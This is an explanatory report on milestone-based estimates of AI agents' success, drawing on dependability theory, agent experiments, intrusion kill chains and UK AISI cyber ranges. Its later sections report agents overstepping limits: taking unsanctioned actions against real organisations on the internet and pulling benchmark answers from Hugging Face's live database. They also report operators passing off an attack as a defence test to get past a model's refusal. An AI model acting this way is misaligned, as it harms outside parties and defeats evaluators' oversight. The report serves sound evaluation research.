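*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) draws a similar distinction for software. An expert might believe that a simple program has no faults, or that a complex program has faults but will almost never fail. The two beliefs need very different evidence, and the researchers think experts would be more comfortable defending the first.

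The evaluator cannot be certain that her argument is right, and her doubt limits what she can claim. Suppose she believes that the probability of success is at most y, but thinks there is a probability x that she is wrong. Bishop and colleagues show that if she assumes the worst whenever she is wrong, so that success is certain, the overall probability is at most:

x + y − xy

With a claim of 1% and a doubt of 5%, the total is 5.95%. More stage tests could reduce the 1%, but the total would never fall below 5%.

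A few complete runs can reduce the effect of an expert's doubt. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than 0.05% of the time. Before any testing, he must allow for a failure probability of about 1.05%, but after only 50 tests without a failure, the figure falls to 0.057%. A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have appeared in those tests, and one that causes rare failures adds little to the failure probability.

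The same reasoning helps less with a campaign, because a rare bypass has many chances to work. Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that no bypass exists, and the campaign consists of 166 complete runs. Before any testing, she has to allow 5% for bypasses. If she makes 50 complete runs and they all fail, the worst remaining possibility is a bypass that works about once in 110 runs, and the allowance falls to 2.5%. After 299 failed runs, it falls to 0.8%. Without her initial confidence, she would need about 50,000 failed runs to get the allowance below 1%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 0.8% depends on her initial judgement that a bypass is unlikely, which no number of failed runs can support.

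## Experiments that compare chained estimates with complete runs

Evaluators can check a chained estimate against the success rate in complete runs if the agent succeeds often enough for them to measure that rate. Højmark and colleagues did this in 2024 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. Their estimates were accurate when a run counted as a success only if it met every milestone in sequence. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them by more than the margin of error.

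### Ten tasks, graded in two ways

The researchers chose tasks in which each step used the result of the one before, which favoured milestones. They adapted several from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose AI assistants. The agent ran Python code in a terminal and solved logic and maths problems. In one task, it had to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. In another, it worked through a series of folders, where a puzzle in each text file pointed to the next file.

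For each task, Højmark and colleagues made 100 complete runs and 100 trials of each stage. The agent had at most 30 messages per run and was instructed to submit an answer at every milestone. The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct answer at every milestone, in the right order. Under the outcome rule, only the final answer mattered.

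The strict success rate fell inside the 97.5% interval around the chained estimate for nine of the ten tasks. The outcome success rate was above the interval for seven tasks and inside it for the other three. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Milestones | Chained estimate | Success rate, strict rule | Success rate, outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freon_volume | 2 | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
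| scavenger_hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| food_sales | 2 | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |
| debugging_program | 2 | 36.4% | 30% | 40% |
| double_then_double | 8 | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |
| agent_script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

The difference between the last two columns is the percentage of runs that succeeded but did not satisfy the milestones. Across all ten tasks, 582 of the 1,000 complete runs ended with the right answer, and 461 of those also satisfied the strict rule. The other 121, or 21% of the successes, missed a milestone or met the milestones out of order. The chained estimates averaged 44.4%, while the complete runs succeeded 46.1% of the time under the strict rule and 58.2% under the outcome rule. The excluded successes therefore account for 12.1 of the 13.8 percentage points between the chained estimates and the outcome rate, and other causes account for the remaining 1.7.

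The number of milestones did not determine how many successes the estimate missed. In double_then_double, the agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result, and every successful run satisfied all eight milestones. In freon_volume, where the agent calculates quantities of a refrigerant under different conditions, a third of all runs reached the right answer without satisfying both milestones.

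Some of the seven misses were narrow. For the task collatz_sequence, the outcome rate was 76% and the top of the interval was 75.3%, a difference well within the sampling error of 100 complete runs. The misses for freon_volume and scavenger_hunt were 26 and 31 percentage points, which is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

A more serious limitation is that the agents succeeded in at least 25% of runs on every task but one, and evaluators have little need for milestones when success is that common. The exception was agent_script, in which the agent changes a program, runs it and changes it again in response to the output. The agent succeeded in three of 100 runs on this task, 30 times the estimated rate. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, but even 0.6% is several times the estimate.

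### How seven poor solutions spoiled an estimate

The estimate for agent_script was also too low under the strict rule, at 0.1% against a measured 1%. Seven of the 100 first-stage trials passed. All seven had the right answer, but the work behind it looked poor. Every second-stage trial started from one of these seven, and the estimate implies that about one in 100 second-stage trials passed.

Højmark and colleagues then repeated the second stage from a human-written solution. The estimate rose to 4.3%, which implies that the agent passed this stage more than half the time. This estimate was more than four times too high, whereas the one from the earlier starting state had been ten times too low. The researchers concluded that the agent's weak early solutions had harmed its later work.

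The low estimate may reflect an unlucky sample, since it is based on only seven saved solutions. If one in ten of the solutions that pass the first stage is good enough to build on, a sample of seven has a 48% chance of containing none. The 1% figure is also uncertain, since it comes from a single success. An agent with a true rate of 0.3%, the top of the interval, would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

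Later work suggests that agents' own earlier mistakes often hold them back. Sinha and colleagues looked through failed runs for signs of this, such as an agent misjudging its progress because of something wrong it had written earlier. They found such signs in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in the household simulation ALFWorld, though they caution that judging individual steps on these tasks is subjective. Defining milestones as states does not remove this problem, since all seven poor solutions reached the state "the program produces the right output".

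### Why successful runs missed the milestones

Højmark and colleagues give four reasons why a successful run can fail to match the milestones, but they do not count how many of the excluded successes each reason explains. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the error better milestones would have removed.

An agent repairing a large program can often start with any of several bugs, so a fixed sequence of steps excludes most of the ways to finish. A milestone defined as a state allows different orders, as long as the state lasts. For example, "three of the five bugs are fixed" is true whichever three the agent chose. In the website task from Google DeepMind's tests, an agent that installs Flask early will already meet the Flask milestone when it signs up for the data service. For the early installation to count, the evaluator has to start the next stage from the agent's own saved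 states, because a human-written starting point would not have Flask installed.

An agent can also pass a stage by guessing. One subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still guess correctly 1 time in 12. Rewording the milestone does not help, because an agent that guesses never has the information the milestone describes. The error grows as the task becomes harder. If an agent works out the answer in 1% of runs and guesses in the rest, it succeeds about 9% of the time, while the chained estimate is close to 1%. The evaluator needs to redesign the task so that guesses rarely succeed, or measure how often they succeed and add that to the estimate.

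Guessing causes less trouble when a correct guess creates the required state. An intruder who guesses a password holds working credentials, as does one who steals it. The milestone "holds working credentials" therefore covers both, while "steals the password file" would exclude the intruder who guessed.

In other runs, the researchers expected the agent to express Kipchoge's speed in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. A state milestone covers this if it accepts the speed in any unit. It would still exclude an agent that works out how many marathons fit into the distance and multiplies by Kipchoge's time for one, since that agent never calculates a speed. The milestone "Knows the distance to the Moon and Kipchoge's marathon time" covers all three methods, but a model that remembers both figures from training meets it before doing anything.

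Finally, the grader sometimes missed the agent's progress, for example because the agent forgot to submit an intermediate answer or submitted it in the wrong format. An evaluator who can check a milestone in a file or database doesn't need the agent to report it. But when the milestone is that the agent has certain information, there may be no trace of it outside the model. The models could sometimes give the correct output of a long program without running it, for instance. A correct later step can show that the agent had the information but not when it got it, so the evaluator cannot tell where one stage ended and the next began.

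### Whether to rely on the method

Højmark and colleagues trusted only complete runs among the methods they tested, and they advised against using the others for critical decisions. They also expected milestones to become less useful over time, because a fixed list is likely to cover a smaller share of the solutions as tasks become more complex. One of their examples is a website for playing hexagonal chess, which a programmer can build with many different tools and designs. The Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the milestone method also struggled to define milestones for a task involving a computer worm, because the task's course depended on how another language model responded.

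Højmark and colleagues thought the method did suit a narrow range of tasks. They gave the Bitcoin wallet task as a particularly good example and found it hard to imagine another way of doing it. But as described earlier, an agent that writes its own code can create an address without downloading a wallet program. Since even this task has a bypass, their pessimism about harder tasks seems justified.

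The fallback for stages that an agent never passes did even worse. A human expert looks through several possible next messages, picks the first that makes progress, and applies a penalty that depends on its position in the list. Picking even the first message halves the estimate, so the method penalises an agent at every step even when it needs no help. Eight such messages give 1/256, or about 0.4%, which was the method's estimate for double_then_double, on which the agent succeeded 96% of the time.

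A defender of milestones could reply that the error in the experiment came from badly chosen milestones, not from the multiplication. The estimates were accurate whenever their assumption held, so milestones with fewer bypasses should remove most of the error. For nine of the ten tasks, the estimate was within about a factor of two of the outcome rate. That may be good enough when the alternative is a hundred failed runs, after which the success rate could still be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

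This is a good reason to use a chained estimate as a lower bound on what an agent can do, but a weaker reason to use one in an inability argument, which needs an upper bound. The factor of two also comes from tasks on which the planned route was fairly easy, and the experiment's only difficult task had by far the largest relative error.

A more modest defence of stage results is that they help explain failures. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security task on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing a state reached earlier in the run. The records for each stage showed that it had usually not reached that state. A milestone can help with this kind of diagnosis even if other routes avoid it, because the evaluator is asking where the agent failed on one particular route. The paper treats stage results and complete runs as complementary because they answer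 different questions.

### Later tests of stage rates

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, with each stage starting from states the agent itself reached by succeeding at the earlier stages. Some recent benchmarks compare results on parts of a task with results on the whole, and they show that testing stages separately can overestimate or underestimate success on the full task.

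The product of the stage rates equals the overall success rate if the evaluator counts every rate within the same complete runs. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026) does this for agents that have to leave a building, travel outdoors, enter another building and find an object. For each stage, it divides the number of runs that completed that stage and all earlier ones by the number that completed all the earlier ones. If 100 runs start, 60 get outside, 30 cross to the other building, 15 enter it and 6 find the object, the rates are 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to 6%. This works even if the stages are not independent. But it saves no computing, because the evaluator has already made the complete runs. Also, if no run passes some stage, the later rates are undefined.

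Multiplying pass rates from stages measured separately can give the wrong success rate for the whole task. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long sequences of tasks that involve calling software services, and also on each segment alone. For sequences of two segments, the product of the separate pass rates matched the observed success rate, at about 84%. For sequences of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the agents completed 74.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, which would give about 35% for sequences of 20, but it completed 72.7%. That result corresponds to a pass rate of 98.4% per segment, so it failed about a third as often per segment as it did in the separate tests.

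The benchmark's creators suggest two causes for the shortfall. First, a complete sequence is graded mainly on its final result and on the earlier checks that later work depends on, so an agent can fail some intermediate checks and still succeed, which makes the run a bypass. Second, an agent's performance is consistent within a session, so one that handles the early segments tends to handle the later ones. Testing each segment from a fresh start misses this consistency, but a chained estimate that starts each stage from the agent's own successes would include it. Such an estimate would therefore probably fall short by less than the benchmark's 33 percentage points.

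*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) gives an example of the opposite effect, in simulated scientific investigations where an agent must commit to a conclusion at each stage. Among investigations that reached the end, the better of two models got the first stage right 81% to 85% of the time. It got the fifth stage right in 49% of the five-stage investigations, and the eighth in 38% of the longest ones. The later stages are no harder on their own, but they depend on earlier findings, the agent's records and sometimes its own earlier conclusions. An evaluator who tested each stage from a correct set of records would probably overestimate the agent's success.

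Even here, strict milestones would exclude some correct final answers. Of 310 five-stage investigations that reached the end, about 152 were right at the last stage, and 107 were right at every stage. So roughly three in ten correct final conclusions came after an earlier mistake.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives a lower bound on an agent's chance of completing every stage of a task correctly. If the agent completes each stage with at least a certain probability from every correct entry state, its chance of completing them all correctly is at least the product of those probabilities, even when the stages depend on one another.

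*Imaging-101* (2026) has the clearest cases of an agent completing a task despite failing its parts in separate tests. It tests whether coding agents can reconstruct images from scientific data, and separately whether they can plan the solution and write its components. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got both the plan and the components wrong for 22 tasks, but completed 3 of them when attempting the whole task because it could review and correct its work. On other tasks it got both parts right but failed the whole task, often because the components did not fit together. Multiplying its planning and coding scores to estimate its success on whole tasks would miss both effects.

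Højmark and colleagues had recommended established methods for sampling rare events. Parulekar and Liu use such methods, and so does *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which applies subset simulation to prompts and raises the required severity of the model's response in steps that no response can skip. Both papers study single responses, however, and a comparable score for an agent's progress through a long task is much harder to find.

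### Actions and states compared directly

An evaluator could compare the two kinds of milestone by calculating a chained estimate with each and checking both against complete runs. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *LlamaTouch* (2024), which compares ways of detecting whether an agent has completed a task on a phone.

The researchers recorded a person completing each of 496 tasks in Android apps. They then marked the "essential states" on the screen, such as the words "Your cart is empty" after a task to empty a shopping cart. Four agents attempted the tasks, and human reviewers judged 121 of their runs successful. Checking for the recorded sequence of actions identified none of these runs, and a looser version that allowed extra actions in between identified one. Checking for the essential states identified 96, or 79%. An agent that searches an app store for "Excel"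 instead of "Microsoft Excel" departs from the recorded actions, even though both searches find the same app.

Many failed runs also met the essential states. The published rates imply that about 171 runs met them, of which human reviewers rejected about 75. In a chained estimate, a milestone in the middle of a task that is too easy to meet does little harm as long as the next stage starts from a fair sample of the states that meet it, because that stage's success rate will then be lower. But if the check on the final goal is too easy, the estimate will be too high.

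These results are more useful for recognising the end of a task than for dividing it, because all the essential states are on a single screen, usually the last one, for 441 of the 496 tasks. About 7% of the marked conditions are actions, and some of these can be bypassed. For example, an annotator might mark a click on the "Uninstall" button for a task to delete the YouTube app, but if the app was never installed, the task is complete without any click. The condition "YouTube is not installed" would cover this case. The researchers suggest asking experts to review the states and marking different ones for different routes, which amounts to using disjunctive milestones.

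The problem persists with newer agents. In the human review by Kamiński and colleagues, people accepted about half of the results that had failed the milestones (230 of 461).

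## Real intrusions and AI agents that left the planned route

Security analysts have long described intrusions as a sequence of stages, which an evaluator can borrow as milestones for a cyberattack. But studies of real attacks have contradicted the original claim that every intruder must pass every stage in the best-known list, and intruders can avoid several of those stages even when the evaluator rewrites them as states. She has more control in a simulated network, where she decides which routes exist. Even so, in two incidents in 2026, AI agents in security tests looked for solutions outside the test.

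### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided an intrusion into seven stages. They worked for the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and called the sequence a kill chain, after a military term for finding and attacking a target:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruders choose a target and gather information about it.
2. Weaponization: they hide malicious software in something they can send, such as an Office document.
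3. Delivery: they get it to the target, for example by email, through a website or on a USB drive.
4. Exploitation: the software starts running, through a flaw in a program or because a user opens it.
5. Installation: it sets up a way for the intruders to stay in the system.
6. Command and control: it contacts the intruders' server, and they begin to direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: they steal data or do whatever else they came to do.

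They wrote that an intruder "must progress successfully through each stage", so defenders could stop an attack by blocking any one stage. They illustrated the point with three attempts by one group over seven months. In the second attempt, the group changed how it packaged and delivered its software and got past the defences at those stages, but a defence at another stage stopped it.

An analyst who detects an intruder at one stage can assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. A chained estimate relies on the same assumption.

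For his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Paul Pols studied real attacks by a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. In a white paper on the same work, *The Unified Kill Chain*, he reports that his case studies disproved the assumption that attackers must pass through every phase in a fixed sequence. He adds that an attacker who bypasses a phase also bypasses the defences attached to it.

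One attack that skips a phase is enough to refute the claim that every attack must go through all of them, so it doesn't matter much that the thesis centres on one group, Fancy Bear. But that group's behaviour is a poor guide to how often an AI agent would skip a phase.

Pols thought the original chain focused too much on malware and on getting past a network's outer defences. His replacement, which Microsoft dates to 2017, combines the kill chain with MITRE ATT&CK and has 18 phases, including social engineering (deceiving people) and pivoting (using one compromised machine to reach others). Since attackers can skip phases, he recommends that defenders focus on those that occur most often or are vital to reaching the goal. An evaluator can use only the vital phases as milestones.

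In *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, Malone (2016) quotes a colleague who considered the original kill chain excellent for attacks from outside but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who steals data already has the access that an outsider spends the first six stages trying to get.

The kill chain could be defended by reading its stages broadly. Hutchins and colleagues count tricking a user as exploitation, so perhaps an email that persuades someone to reveal a password is both a delivery and an exploitation. The claim would then hold for some attacks, but broader stages specify less about what an evaluator should check, or what an agent should have when the evaluator starts it on the next stage.

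### The seven stages as states

Some stages fail as milestones because they prescribe a method. The evaluator can restate each one as a condition and look for a route that avoids that condition. The table covers an attack whose goal is to steal data from a company.

| Stage | Restated as a state | A route that avoids the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker knows enough to reach the target | None, but an insider starts in this state |
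| Weaponization | The attacker holds malicious software that works on the target | Logging in with a stolen password |
| Delivery | That software is on the target's system | Logging in with a stolen password |
| Exploitation | The attacker can run commands inside the network | Taking the data from an outside supplier that holds a copy |
| Installation | The attacker can get back in after losing access | Taking everything in one session |
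| Command and control | The attacker can direct activity inside the network from outside | Malicious software that needs no instructions |
| Actions on objectives | The attacker has the data | None, because this is the goal |

The new wording does not help with weaponization and delivery, because the condition still mentions malicious software. Installation and command and control become proper states, but an intruder can still avoid them. Hutchins and colleagues themselves contrast the intruders they studied, who work by hand, with earlier threats from self-spreading programs.

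"Can run commands inside the network" is the most useful of the seven because it comes midway through the attack and holds for an intruder who used malicious software, one who logged in with a stolen password, and an employee at his own desk. To cover the supplier as well, the evaluator could write "someone involved in the attack can use an account or machine that is able to read the data". This covers almost any theft, but it has the drawback of broad states described earlier. An insider meets it before doing anything, and so does everyone if the company has left the data on a public web page.

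The states also cover attackers who benefit from someone else's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. An agent that finds an opening left by another attacker can run commands inside the network without breaking in itself, so the milestone "exploits a flaw in the server" would exclude it.

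Evaluators normally restore the target to a clean condition before each run, so no agent finds an opening left by an earlier one. RAND points out that real organisations sometimes patch a system only partly or fail to clean up after an earlier incident. A first-stage success rate measured on clean machines will be too low for those organisations, even if the milestone is a true bottleneck.

Some newer tests don't use a single chain. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, builds the scenarios in its *CyScenarioBench* on attack trees that record what each step requires. Irregular argues that tests of isolated tasks underestimate the risk, because models often do well on single tasks and then fail to combine them. That observation seems to support the opposite conclusion, since testing such a model only on single tasks would make it look more dangerous than it is.

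### Average steps and complete attacks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or AI agents can practise attacks. The UK's AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

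In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks on this range. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Twenty-two steps out of 32 is 69%, more than twice the share of attempts that succeeded. The gap arises because the average is a sum over all the steps:

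average steps = P(at least 1 step) + P(at least 2 steps) + … + P(all 32 steps)

Only the last of the 32 terms is the probability of a complete attack, and it can be zero even when the other 31 are high. An average of 22 steps over ten attempts is consistent with anything from zero to six complete attacks. All ten attempts could have stopped after step 22, or six could have finished while a seventh completed 28 steps and the other three completed none. In the actual test, the three complete attacks account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 each.

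An evaluator could estimate a success rate from the average by assuming that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at its first failure. An agent that averages 22 steps would then pass each step 97.6% of the time and finish 46% of its attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with that estimate, because the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. For Opus 4.6, the same method gives a success rate of about 22%, but an agent with that rate would fail all ten attempts only about 9% of the time, so the steps are probably not equally hard.

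Results from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, support this. The range simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts but the seven-step range in 3 of 10. The number of steps depends on how finely the designers divided the attack.

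The same update reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the longer range in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 of 10. These figures are for models from the spring of 2026, each limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that performance was still rising at that limit, so even the share of complete attacks applies only to a particular token limit.

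Step counts are better for finding where a model gets stuck than for estimating its success, and they may not show why it got stuck. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the openly available model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a pattern does not show whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or cannot sustain a long attack. Milestones could help distinguish these explanations if the evaluator restarts the model where it stalled, with a short history and a fresh budget. If the model then gets past that point, the length of the attack was probably the obstacle.

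The way evaluators count steps also determines whether they notice a bypass. If an agent goes straight from step 10 to step 20, a score based on the furthest step reached gives it credit for nine steps it never took and doesn't show the shortcut. Counting only the steps observed makes the agent appear to have done worse than one that followed the plan. AISI describes its ranges as sequential attack chains, so their designers intended each step to depend on those before it. An evaluator would have to check the successful runs for missing steps to confirm that the agents followed the sequence.

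Even a complete attack on a range covers only part of a real attack. The agent starts with access to the network, so the measured success rate is conditional on that access. The ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than many real networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The ranges are harder in another respect, because they leave out insiders and other routes available in a real company. AISI concludes only what the test can support, a lower bound: Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access.

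*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that by August 2026, the ability to complete an intrusion against a weakly defended company network had spread beyond a small set of closed models. When an agent finishes a cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts, an evaluator can count completed runs instead of relying on milestones. Milestones would become useful again on ranges with active defenders, which AISI says it is building.

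### Two rates that belong to different attacks

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tested six AI agents separately on two parts of an attack. In the web part, the agent gets the address of a web application and looks for security flaws to exploit. In the network part, it gets the address of an entry point to a company-like network and tries to take over as much of the network as it can. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints about where to look and what was wrong, it reached 33.0% and 46.3%.

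The evaluator cannot multiply the two rates, because neither is the probability that a run gets from one milestone to the next. Chaining them as if they were stages of a single attack would give an estimate of 0.161 × 0.317, or 5.1%, and about 15% with the hints.

The 16.1% is the share of 110 known flaws, spread over 15 applications, that the agent exploited in an average attempt. Any one flaw that lets an intruder into the system is enough. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the flaws (28%), and these were in 12 of the 15 applications (80%). Some flaws do not let an intruder run commands, so the chance of finding a usable way in is presumably below 80%, but it could still be far above 16.1%.

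The network rate of 31.7% is also an average, so it has the same weakness as an average step count. Liu, Dai and colleagues report that the best agents took over nearly everything in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others. An intruder who wants one particular database needs to know how often the agent reaches that machine, which the average doesn't show.

The two parts also aren't consecutive stages of one attack. The network part begins at an entry point the researchers chose, in networks separate from the 15 web applications. In one of those networks, the intended path starts with breaking into the company's internal wiki. The network rate already includes the difficulty of that break-in, so multiplying it by the web rate would count the first stage of the attack twice. A proper chained estimate would need one network and one goal, with the second stage starting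 from the agent's own successful break-ins.

If "knows where the flaw is" is treated as a milestone, dividing the agent's success rate without hints (16.1%) by its rate with hints (33.0%) suggests that it reaches the milestone unaided about 49% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because each web task had a limit of 150 steps and an agent that receives a hint saves the steps it would have spent searching. It therefore has more steps left to complete the task than an agent that found the flaw by itself.

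The two parts check success in different ways, and only the network part accepts unforeseen routes. There, the agent proves that it controls a machine by placing a marker file on it, and it can gain control by any method. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 used a standard attack tool and failed to take over a machine, but in another it wrote its own program and succeeded.

In the web part, the grading program first confirms that the attack had a real effect, then compares the flaw's location with the benchmark's list. An agent that exploits an unlisted flaw gets no credit. Six senior security experts had worked on the benchmark, but the agents still found valid flaws that were not on the list. One was a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a program for generating images, for which the benchmark listed no undisclosed flaws.

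A fixed list is reasonable for comparing agents, since all of them face the same 110 targets. But if "exploits a listed flaw" were a milestone, it would leave out any run that got in through an unlisted one. The ComfyUI case shows that agents do find unlisted flaws, though we can't tell from Liu, Dai and colleagues' success rates how often one would have been enough for a complete attack.

A benchmark's designer can also make a state necessary. Some machines in this benchmark restart periodically during the test, so an agent has to be able to get back in afterwards. This makes the installation stage of the kill chain a requirement within those networks, although a thief who finishes in one session doesn't need it.

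People can get round a model's refusal, even though it can look like another barrier of this kind. Liu, Dai and colleagues excluded 12 trials from Claude Opus 4.7's results because the model declined to attack the target. But *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a real campaign whose operators used a commercial coding agent by passing the work off as a test of defences. "The model agrees to attack a company" would not have been a bottleneck in that campaign, because the operators didn't need the model to agree to an attack.

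### Agents that went outside the range

In July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, AISI found that some agents had left the planned route in a way the designers had not prepared for. It had run seven models on the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond the scope of the task and took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

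AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These are not reliable rates for either model, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left material that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. To measure the models' full ability, it had also arranged for their usual safety filters to be off. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. Its designers expected the agents to attack only the simulated network, but nothing in the environment enforced this, and the agents had no specific instruction to stay within it.

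The actions were attempts to solve the task, but AISI reports that they failed, so they don't count as bypasses. It also says that several came close to succeeding, and that stopping them depended on people being alert. Suppose an agent tries an outside route in 21% of its runs and one such attempt in a hundred works. Bypasses would then occur in about 0.2% of runs, twice the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example of an inability argument. A chained estimate based on the simulated network would include none of them.

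AISI's test setup is part of the explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent wrongly believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and less acceptable solutions. It adds that this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

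The mistake resembles an unintended blocking test, since it led agents to look for another route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a similar case, in which a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems after an error made its task unsolvable. An evaluator should block a milestone only if every route the agent might find is safe. AISI now plans to control internet access more tightly, monitor agents so that it can stop them during a run, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

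### Test solutions from outside the test

A week before AISI discovered its incident, OpenAI disclosed one in which the agents had succeeded. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an internal test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, again with the usual safeguards off. The test was ExploitGym, a public benchmark of whether models can exploit software flaws. The models correctly inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, held the solutions. *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, they obtained the solutions from one of Hugging Face's live databases.

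The benchmark's designers had assumed that an agent would have to exploit the given flaw to produce a correct answer. In a sealed environment, that step would be close to a true bottleneck. It stopped being one once the agents could reach a copy of the answers, although neither the milestone nor the agents' skill at exploiting the given flaws had changed. OpenAI had used a restricted research environment and AISI had chosen an open one, so the assumption can fail whether or not the designers mean to let the agent out.

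How an evaluator should score such a run depends on what she wants to measure. If she wants to measure how well a model exploits the given software, a copied answer is a false success, and counting it would make her estimate too high. A real company's network also has no published solution for an attacker to copy. Both are reasons to discard the run.

If she is assessing danger, discarding the run would be a serious mistake, because the models got their answers by attacking a real organisation's systems, which is arguably a more worrying ability than the one the benchmark measures. It would be sensible to leave the run out of the benchmark score and report it separately as a successful attack on a different target. A developer who recorded it only as an invalid run would discard direct evidence against any claim that the model cannot carry out such attacks.

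Agents look for solutions outside the intended route often enough that evaluators should expect it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol was the model most likely to search the internet for solutions.

An evaluator can close the environment completely, which restores the bottlenecks but removes the outside routes that a real attacker could use. She can open it, as AISI did, but that puts other people at risk. She can also simulate some of the outside world. AISI did this in September 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions against simulated outside targets more often than the company's earlier models had. Such a simulation could let an evaluator count bypasses without exposing anyone to them, although it would contain only the outside routes that its designers included.

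## Expert judgement that a stage is necessary

Evaluators can't release a pathogen or attack a real power grid to see whether agents reach the goal without passing a milestone, so for such attacks they have to rely on experts. An expert can judge whether every attack must pass a stage, or estimate how often attackers would pass it. Recent risk models mostly use the estimate, which experts give after the modellers have decided which stages to include.

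### An inability argument built on the easiest attacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into claims that a developer can test. The developer first writes risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security training, such as a data analyst, uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The AI must not raise this person to the level of the next type of attacker, an apprentice with one to three years of experience.

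The developer then chooses proxy tasks, here two sets of security puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Experiments with people, or expert estimates, show what score an apprentice would get. If the AI scores below that level even with good tools and prompts, the developer concludes that this risk model is not a concern.

No developer can test every risk model, so the template concentrates on those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI cannot help with those, the researchers argue, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This is a claim of necessity, because it assumes that harder attacks also require those abilities. But an attacker can talk an employee into revealing a password without finding a software flaw, and an AI that fails both sets of puzzles could still help with that.

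Experts also tend to rank attacks by how hard they are for people, but different attacks may be hard for an AI. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 security challenges. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection, but only about 6% on those about exploiting flaws. The groups of challenges may have differed in difficulty, and newer models are far more capable. Still, a developer who tested only exploitation would have missed the model's strongest skill.

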